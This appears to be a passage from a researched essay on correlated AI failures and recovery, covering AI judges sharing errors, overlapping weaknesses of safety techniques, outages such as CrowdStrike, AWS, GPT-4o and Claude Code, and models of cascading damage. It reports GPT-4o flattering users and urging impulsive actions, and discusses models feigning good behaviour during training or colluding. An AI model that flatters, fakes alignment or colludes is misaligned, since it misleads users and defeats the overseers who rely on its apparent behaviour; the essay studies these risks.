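Organisations increasingly use one AI system to check another, but the checker may miss the other system's mistakes if the two are similar. This could undermine sceptics' expectation that people will notice errors because nobody is hiding them.

If two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 1% of questions and agree on 82%, so about 1.2% of their agreed answers will be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as among the three frontier judges, they will both be wrong on about 6% of questions and agree on 92%, so about 6.6% of their agreed answers will be wrong. When the second model agrees with the first, the chance of error therefore falls from 10% to about 6.6%, but the user may think it has fallen to about 1%.

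All nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who were divided on many items, so some of these errors are debatable. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best single member.

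Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. A company that relied on an AI judge's scores to compare products could therefore choose the worse one.

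Using more varied models as checkers helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose sets of five models whose answers differed most in how they were put together, beyond differences in meaning. Under a majority vote, these sets gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other sets of similar ability. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker models to six frontier ones. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. A buyer who wants the most accurate answer may therefore choose a less independent panel.

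### Whether safety techniques fail together

Developers hope to make AI safe by combining several imperfect techniques, so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this depends heavily on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing at once if their failures are independent, but a 10% chance if they always fail together.

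Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments. All three may fail under the same five conditions, such as when a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or when judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Six of the seven techniques may fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting on goals of its own, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than competing systems for the foreseeable future.

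They also found debate and representation engineering to be a promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and it avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work together in practice.

These are judgments about what might go wrong, not measured failure rates, and the paper describes its analysis as exploratory. The analysis is also rough in places. For a technique in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, the table lists no exposure to deception or collusion, while the discussion says both may occur. Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together. Still, if most companies rely on the same few techniques, switching suppliers would not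 necessarily protect a customer from a flaw in those techniques.

### One fault, one repair

A count of shared errors doesn't show that shared faults can be easier to fix. If 100 organisations have the same fault, many users will report similar symptoms and one supplier may be able to correct it for everybody, whereas engineers would have to find and fix 100 different faults one by one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared system need not be a single model. In its hiring simulations, firms did best when they all used one system that pooled many algorithms, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all used one ordinary algorithm. That result is about choosing good candidates, though, and a pooled system could still go down for everyone at once.

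The advantage holds if somebody recognises the fault, if one supplier controls the part that contains it, and if users receive the correction before the harm is permanent. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't correct every copy. Withdrawing a faulty teacher model also doesn't fix the student models that other companies have already trained on its answers. If the fault comes from data or methods that every supplier uses, there may be no better model to switch to. Organisations would then have to stop using AI for the task until someone found a remedy, and they can do that only where people or older software can still do the work.

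## How have large shared failures been noticed and repaired so far?

Several widely used systems have failed in recent years, and the companies that run them have published detailed accounts of how they recovered. The failures can be compared by how many people or machines each one affected, how long people took to notice it and then to repair it, and what made the repair possible. The first two outages below began in ordinary automated software, so they are evidence about dependence on shared systems rather than about AI itself.

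### Two outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a program that checks such updates had a bug and approved a file containing bad data. When Falcon loaded the file, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But this file was a rapid update, meant to keep up with new threats, and it skipped those stages.

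Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The figure is rough because it is based on a sample of crash reports from customers who choose to send them. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet received it. That was quick enough here but would be far too slow for the fastest computer worms or a stock-market flash crash.

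The error accidentally prevented computers that had already crashed from receiving the correction over the internet, but people could still repair each one by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, could measure the outage's effects on American hospitals because they were already scanning the hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. Of the 1,098 services disrupted, 239 directly involved patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Hospitals that lose such systems often have to work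 without them, which many are poorly prepared to do and which makes medical errors more likely. The study tracked internet connections, so it couldn't measure how many patients were harmed.

The second outage struck Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Three independent copies of a program updated the addresses so that the work could continue if one copy failed, but the way the copies interacted caused the outage. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's main address in the region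 no longer led to any server, and none of the three copies could restore it.

Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. The rest of the repair took nearly twelve more hours because the first failure had caused others. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to them, and it tried to renew so many at once that they expired before it finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers held back incoming work and restarted selected machines until the system caught up. Later, automatic health checks began taking healthy servers out of service, and engineers had to switch off the safeguard that was making this worse.

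The fault also hindered repair by breaking internal tools that the engineers needed and by keeping customers from reporting problems through the support centre for nearly three hours. The support centre had moved to another region, as AWS intended, but a faulty response from a different system locked legitimate users out.

AWS gives no count of the people affected. The fault was in one region, Northern Virginia, but heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it crippled the messaging app Signal for hours. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies.

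### Two faulty AI updates

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many of them encountered this behaviour.

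OpenAI's usual signals had been misleading. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and users in a small trial liked the result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the good results.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and could switch everyone back to it from its own servers.

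One of the best-documented AI failures of 2026 took much longer to fix. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the assistant's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning in some sessions, including its reasons for what it was doing. On 16 April, it instructed the assistant to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, 47 days after making the first.

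Users began complaining soon after the first change. But the three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic says users who sent in specific examples made the repairs possible. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), users had meanwhile assumed that they were causing the problem themselves.

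Anthropic also tested whether AI could have caught the bug by giving two of its models the faulty code and the code around it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better AI code review may therefore shorten such episodes, although the engineers running this test already knew which code to look at.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

Unlike users of Claude Code, the subpostmasters who ran British Post Office branches risked prison if they complained about faulty software. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, across all its branches. The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that bugs in Horizon could produce losses in a branch's accounts that were "illusory rather than real". The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for money that had never gone missing.

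About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more were wrongly suspended or lost their contracts. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

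The subpostmasters noticed the discrepancies, but they could not get the Post Office to accept that Horizon was the cause. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) recounts that for years the Post Office often answered their complaints by asserting that Horizon was "robust". The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that system was in use.

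Complaints about Horizon were easier to dismiss because an imaginary shortfall looks much like theft or careless bookkeeping, so anyone who trusted the system would take a complaint for an excuse. The bugs appeared only from time to time, which made them hard for a single branch to demonstrate. Branches also had to complain to the same organisation that was accusing them.

The subpostmasters made headway when they formed an alliance and sued together. Much of the evidence that helped them came from inside Fujitsu. Computer Weekly reports that the judge found two witnesses extremely useful. One was a whistleblower who had worked at Fujitsu, and the other was Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account, whom the Post Office itself had called. In December 2019, nearly twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the judge compared the Post Office's case to maintaining that the Earth is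 flat.

Putting the harm right has taken years more, and money can't undo the suicides or the years in prison. The Post Office's chair, Railton, says in *We apologise unreservedly* that 9,100 victims have received more than £1.2 billion. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims in one compensation scheme by the end of the year, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

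Horizon had no goals and did nothing to protect itself, but people defended it. This counts against the sceptic's expectation that errors come to light because nobody is hiding them. When an unintended fault harms people whose complaints would embarrass an institution, the institution may resist correcting the fault.

### Loud and quiet failures

| Failure | Affected | Until noticed | Until repaired | What made repair possible |
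|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes at most | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; about ten days until 99% of computers were back | People who could reach each computer |
| AWS, 2025 | Services in one region and their users elsewhere; no count | Almost at once; 50 minutes to find the source | About 14.5 hours | Engineers who could override the automation |
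| GPT-4o, 2025 | Unknown share of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | About two days after full release | About four days after full release | A saved earlier version and central control |
| Claude Code, 2026 | No count | Users complained early; more than a week to trace the bug | 47 days from first change to last fix | Specific examples from users |
| Horizon, from 2000 | About 1,000 people prosecuted and thousands suspended or dismissed | Nearly 20 years until the court ruling | Compensation unfinished in June 2026 | A joint lawsuit and evidence from insiders |

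The CrowdStrike and AWS failures were obvious because computers stopped working and users clearly weren't at fault. The failures of Claude Code and Horizon were harder to notice because the systems kept running and the symptoms had other plausible explanations, such as a badly worded request or a dishonest subpostmaster. The GPT-4o update was somewhere in between. It worked normally and pleased many users, but its flattery was blatant enough that others objected within days. A subtler change in the same direction might have lasted much longer.

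The severity of the harm does not determine how soon people correct it. Horizon ruined lives in public, but people disputed the cause. Reports from many users help only if the people who receive them take them seriously. In the Horizon case, the reports went to an organisation that had reason to dismiss them. Claude Code's users could compare their experiences online and switch to a competitor, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to listen.

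An independent record also helps people notice failures. The faulty scan reader would be a quiet failure, because a patient with a missed tumour goes home apparently healthy and a later death from cancer looks ordinary. If the same AI system also wrote the medical records and compiled the statistics, doctors might have no independent count of deaths to reveal the fault.

Even obvious failures can be hard to measure. As far as Tully and colleagues know, no American organisation, public or private, can monitor in near real time whether the nation's hospital systems are working, so they had to infer the extent of the CrowdStrike outage from the outside.

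### How far the record can be trusted

People were able to investigate and respond after all five failures, but this is only partly reassuring. Anyone alive to examine the record would find that humanity had survived every time, whether the chance of a failure that killed everyone had been tiny or substantial. The bias is weaker for an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent bad order, which would leave witnesses, but a civilisation that had already suffered one probably couldn't publish a comparison like this.

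Sceptics can fairly reply that disasters short of extinction leave survivors to record them, so if broad failures were often nearly unrecoverable, history should include some that crippled whole countries for years. None of these five came close. This is evidence against a smooth progression from ordinary outages to permanent loss. It is weaker evidence against failures that are harmless up to some threshold and catastrophic beyond it, because they would give little warning.

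The number of cases is also small. Even if one broad failure in ten were unrecoverable, and the record had no survivorship bias, we would see five recoveries in a row 59% of the time. If a thousand failures had all been repaired, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of an unrecoverable one is below about 0.3%. Those failures would also have to be comparable to the one people fear, and most software faults are far smaller.

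Any list of past failures under-represents quiet ones, because it leaves out those that nobody has discovered. The average time to notice a fault therefore looks shorter than it is. Researchers making this comparison in 2005 would probably have left out Horizon.

Companies also write much of the record, and may dispute what part AI played. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from paying or reaching their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that AI tools were involved in only one incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had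 drawn from an outdated internal guide. The Decoder describes a report that an AWS coding tool caused another outage by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be right, because loose access controls would let a tool do this. But a researcher counting AI failures would get different totals depending on whose account they accepted.

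Every repair in the table also relied on people who could still do the work. Technicians went to the crashed computers, and AWS engineers improvised when their automation could not recover. The same faults would have lasted longer if these organisations had replaced their engineers with AI agents running on the service that was down.

None of the failures struck every region and sector at once. More than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected by the CrowdStrike crash, as were Mac and Linux computers. AWS's other regions kept running, though some of their services had trouble. Neither failure cut off the electricity that repairers needed, whereas a wide blackout would.

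The closest thing to an industry-wide AI failure came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026) noted that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that all three failing together is unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error in about 34 minutes, though ChatGPT had further trouble later, and that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. The companies had not confirmed a common cause. Customers who used all three services as backups for one another would still have faced disruption that morning, but the services were back the same day.

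### Learning from failure

A sceptic can answer that this record understates future resilience, because organisations improve their defences after each failure, so small failures make a large one less likely. CrowdStrike promised to release its rapid updates in stages and give customers more control over them. AWS switched off the faulty address system worldwide until it could fix it, and began building tests for the recovery step that had no procedure. OpenAI said it would treat problems such as flattery as grounds for blocking a release. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, and to release risky changes gradually. If the companies keep these promises, any repeat of these failures should be less likely or less harmful.

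That argument is good for failures that are frequent, visible and survivable. It is weaker where the next failure has a new cause, and companies do not always learn from each other's failures. In May 2025 OpenAI publicly warned that favourable tests could miss a change in behaviour and that there was "no such thing as a “small” launch". Eleven months later Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions after weeks of favourable tests. It later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

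Dependence may also grow faster than defences improve, as happened in American critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. And an organisation can't learn from a failure it refuses to admit. The Post Office replaced the original Horizon with an online version in 2010, but wrongful convictions continued until 2015.

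## When does a failure grow faster than people can correct it?

Lessons from one failure help only if people can stop the next one before it causes its most serious harm. Whether they can depends on how fast the damage spreads and how fast they respond. Some damage reaches every victim from a single source, as with the faulty CrowdStrike update. Damage that spreads from each victim to others can be harder to stop because it multiplies.

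Suppose the damage doubles every $d$ hours and people stop it after $T$ hours, which includes the time they need to notice it, find a remedy and apply it. By then it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

If people take three days to correct a failure, damage that doubles once a day grows eightfold, while damage that doubles every six hours grows $2^{12}$-fold, or about 4,000 times. Responding sooner also matters more when damage grows faster. If people need only a day and a half, the slower-growing damage grows about 3 times instead of 8, and the faster-growing damage grows 64 times instead of 4,000.

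### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer began spreading across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and it was small enough to fit in a single packet of data, so an infected computer could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for an earlier worm, Code Red. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

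Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. By the formula, Code Red would have roughly tripled in that time, and Slammer would have doubled more than 400 times. Slammer could not have doubled that often, because about 16 doublings from a single machine were enough to reach all 75,000. The formula stops working when few vulnerable machines are left to infect. Slammer slowed even earlier because its copies clogged the connections they needed to spread.

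The blocking relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the infection. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the team's second paper, reports that airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Although the worm spread too fast for any human response to contain it, it caused no permanent damage. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, so the harm came mainly from overloaded networks and disabled database servers.

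Moore and colleagues warn that a worm with a destructive purpose, or one that exploited a more widespread flaw, would probably have done far more harm than Slammer. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its copies were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little important traffic. Blocking a worm that travelled with ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself.

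Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw about six months earlier, but installing it was the slow step, and tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automatic safeguards can act much faster than people. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and quickly rebounded. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how a large automated programme rapidly sold E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The selling began at 2:32 p.m. During the steepest fall, the contracts lost about 5% of their value in under five minutes, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

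At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the original programme kept selling until 2:51. The episode lasted about thirty minutes, and prices returned to their earlier levels (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *‘Flash Crash’*).

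Nobody could have understood the crash in five seconds. The pause worked because the exchange had decided in advance what should trigger it, and because people and firms were still willing to buy.

Other automatic pauses made matters worse. According to SIFMA, some firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused when prices fell suddenly. This took buyers out of the market for individual shares, where a second crisis lasted until about 3 p.m. A market-wide pause gives buyers time to return, but when each buyer pauses separately, sellers have nobody to sell to.

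Prices are also easier to restore than most things. They can recover as soon as buyers change their minds, whereas somebody has to replace a wrecked transformer or a deleted database.

### When repair depends on what has failed

Slammer and the flash crash left most of the means of repair intact. Three simple models show what can happen when a failure also damages the means of repair. Let $x$ be the share of critical services, such as electricity, communications and payments, that are down. Failed services bring down working ones at a rate of $a\,x(1-x)$ per day. The rate is low when few services have failed or few are still working. The numbers below are illustrative.

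In the first model, crews repair a constant share $c$ of the failed services each day, whatever else is happening. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$, the share that is down changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.5\,x(1-x) - 0.4\,x$$

The failure grows when 10% of services are down, because another 4.5% of all services fail each day and crews restore only 4%. It shrinks when 50% are down, since 12.5% fail each day and crews restore 20%. In both cases, the share of services that are down settles at 20%. Living with a fifth of all critical services broken would be miserable, but the failure would not keep growing.

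In the second model, crews need working services to do their jobs, such as telephones to locate a fault and fuel to reach it. Repair then falls to $c\,x(1-x)$. With the same values of $a$ and $c$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1\,x(1-x)$$

This leads to total failure. As services go down, fewer are left to fail, but repair weakens just as much, so it never catches up. Total failure can be slow. If 1% of services were down at the start, half would be down after about 46 days. If $c$ were even slightly larger than $a$, services would recover from any shock short of a total one. The size of the shock therefore affects how long the process takes but not how it ends.

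In the third model, each repair needs two things that fail separately, such as electricity and communications. If 70% of each is working, crews have both for only about 49% of jobs. Repair becomes $c\,x(1-x)^2$, and with $a = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$ the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.4\,x(1-x) - 0.6\,x(1-x)^2$$

The outcome now depends on whether the initial shock takes down more than a third of services. With 30% down, 8.4% fail each day and crews restore 8.8%, so the failure slowly shrinks, to 1% after about a month. With 40% down, 9.6% fail each day and crews restore only 8.6%, so the failure grows, and 90% of services are down in a little over two weeks.

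| Repair each day | Illustrative rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $c\,x$: crews need nothing that has failed | $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ | Settles with 20% down |
| $c\,x(1-x)$: crews need working services | $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ | Total failure after any shock |
| $c\,x(1-x)^2$: crews need two kinds of working service | $a = 0.4$, $c = 0.6$ | Recovery below one third down, total failure above it |

None of these models includes an adversary. In the second and third, the failure stops the repair crews from keeping up even though it doesn't adapt or target them.

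### Tipping points and stable collapse

The models behave differently because of feedback, which occurs when a change in a system affects that system's later changes. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stabilising feedback, which dampens a change, from destabilising feedback, which enlarges it. The paper compares the system to a ball in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a push over the hilltop sends it into the next valley. The hilltop represents a tipping point. In the third model, that point is at one third, and the next valley represents total failure.

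A collapsed state can have stabilising feedback of its own, which makes it hard to repair even if nobody is trying to preserve it. If crews in the third model got 10% of services working again after a total failure, about 3.6% of all services would fail each day and crews would restore only 0.5%, so the gains would soon disappear. Crews would need to have more than two thirds of services working at the same time before recovery could sustain itself.

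Connections between services make small shocks easier to survive and large ones harder. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

There is good evidence that damage to one service can slow the repair of another. Danziger and Barabási's *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* (2022) uses data on more than 5 million American power cuts during 2019. Most of the time, crews repaired a roughly constant share of the current power cuts, as in the first model. After severe storms and other large shocks, they repaired a smaller share.

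A shortage of crews could also explain the slowdown, so Danziger and Barabási looked at a storm that flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. A shortage should have delayed repairs across the whole area, but crews repaired more than 95% of the power cuts more than 30 kilometres from flooded roads within ten hours, about as fast as without a storm. Within 5 kilometres of a flooded road, 40% of the power cuts took longer than ten hours to repair. Flooding could also have damaged nearby equipment, but the pattern is consistent with crews being unable to get through.

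Danziger and Barabási modelled two networks that each need the other for repairs and found two stable states, one working and one collapsed. They call the collapse a "catch 22" because neither network can recover until the other does. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) uses a different model, in which the system recovers fully if the chance of repairing a failed part is above a critical value and collapses if it is below.

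These models predict a collapsed state, but the storm data show only slower repair, not a self-sustaining collapse. Restarting a power grid after a complete blackout would be a more demanding test. The collapsed state is also stable only while the rates stay the same. In a real crisis, people would disconnect failing systems, ration fuel and improvise, which would lower $a$ and raise $c$. However, the models also assume that every service can still be repaired whenever help comes, and the people who depend on it may not survive the wait.

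### What AI does to the two speeds

AI could speed up both the damage and the repair. Some of the best measurements come from computer security, where researchers record when attackers first exploit a flaw and when a fix becomes available.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. In 2018 they took an average of 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The security company Mandiant's latest estimate is minus seven days, meaning attacks begin on average a week before the fix comes out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This average covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used in secret for months could pull it below zero. But attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from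 71 the year before.

Criminals also now move faster once inside a network. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which may then lock up the victim's data for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14.

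AI does not explain most of this. The handover became faster because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher says most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and organisational failures. However, Mandiant's researchers have seen malicious programs that query a language model while running in order to avoid detection. Operators could block Slammer easily because its copies were recognisable, but they would lose that advantage against a worm that kept rewriting itself.

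A security emergency in October 2026 showed how fast attackers and defenders can now move. PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, according to reports that Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, and by 22 October there had been millions of attempts (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*).

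The defenders also moved fast. A leak made the flaws public on 20 October, and PHP's developers released the fix the next day. Tsai also recorded that some organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fix, a crude measure that required no understanding of the attack. One operator secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours because it had an up-to-date list of what each one ran and tools that could update them automatically (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*).

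The known damage was limited. Attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of successful mass attacks in the first days. Attackers can therefore have a head start in exploiting a flaw in most of the world's websites without causing a catastrophe. This is only one case, though, and undetected break-ins may come to light later.

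Installing the fix was a weak point, as it had been with Slammer. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. AI that writes a fix in minutes will not save much time if the owner of an old server takes months to install it, or has forgotten that the server exists. Automatic installation would be faster, but it would also spread a faulty update faster, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage.

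### Help from outside

The second and third models leave out help from places that the failure has not reached. Suppose that crews from an unaffected region arrive with their own fuel, radios and equipment, and repair a constant share $h$ of the failed services each day. The third model becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.4\,x(1-x) - 0.6\,x(1-x)^2 - h\,x$$

If the outsiders repair 5% of the failed services a day, the tipping point rises from one third to one half, and even the worst collapse levels off with about 83% of services down. If they repair 7% a day, there is no tipping point, and services recover even from total failure. The outsiders are much slower than the local crews, who could repair up to 60% a day in good conditions, but they make such a difference because their work doesn't depend on anything that has failed.

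Growth of this kind can end in permanent loss only if the damage reduces repair capacity and no unaffected region can help. Criminals already attack repair capacity on a small scale. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target their victims' backups and the systems that control access to their networks, so the victims must pay the ransom or rebuild. But those victims can still hire engineers and buy equipment from companies that the attack didn't affect.

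It is much harder for a failure to leave nobody able to help. But distance alone does not protect a region that relies on the same AI systems, because a shared fault could affect it at the same time. Its engineers could help only if they were able to work without those systems and had kept the skills to do so.

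## Could many people misusing weaker AI models do irreversible harm?

Sceptics expect people to recover from broad failures because no adversary is working against the recovery. Mass misuse weakens that argument because each misuser is a small adversary. The AI model doesn't need its own goals, because its user supplies them. It also doesn't need to be the best model available, since a model some months behind the frontier can still do things that no model could do a year or two earlier.

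The sceptic can answer that most of these people want money or revenge, unlike the power-seeking AI that Carlsmith and Ord describe. They often get in one another's way. They also need society to keep working, since a thief needs shops that accept the stolen money and a blackmailer needs victims who can pay. Few have any reason to stop civilisation recovering. And because they don't coordinate, nobody is timing their attacks for when every safeguard is down.

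This answer works well for harms such as fraud, where the total harm depends on what most misusers do. It is much weaker if one person could cause a disaster alone, because the risk then depends mostly on the few people with the rarest motives.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made this worry precise in 2019, as the scientist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a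 few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it harmed them greatly.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". The project that built the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that they would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which somebody discovers a simple way to make them, and concludes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". That world would be more dangerous than ours even if no more people wanted to destroy a city, because those who did would have the means. AI could have a similar effect if it let one person do what now takes a trained team.

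The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites an early version of the idea from 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must inevitably destroy itself.

Bostrom doesn't try to prove the vulnerable world hypothesis, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes an opposing "friendly world hypothesis", that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and sees a range of positions in between. He also notes that the danger of a discovery depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. If that is right, societies can make themselves less vulnerable by improving their defences, instead of relying entirely on mass surveillance.

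Devastation also need not be existential, since survivors of a war fought with easy nukes might rebuild. But if they still knew the simple method for making the weapons, the rebuilt civilisation would be as vulnerable as the last, and could collapse again even if nobody was trying to prevent recovery.

### How small chances add up

Suppose that 100,000 people are able to cause a disaster, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

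$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 63%.

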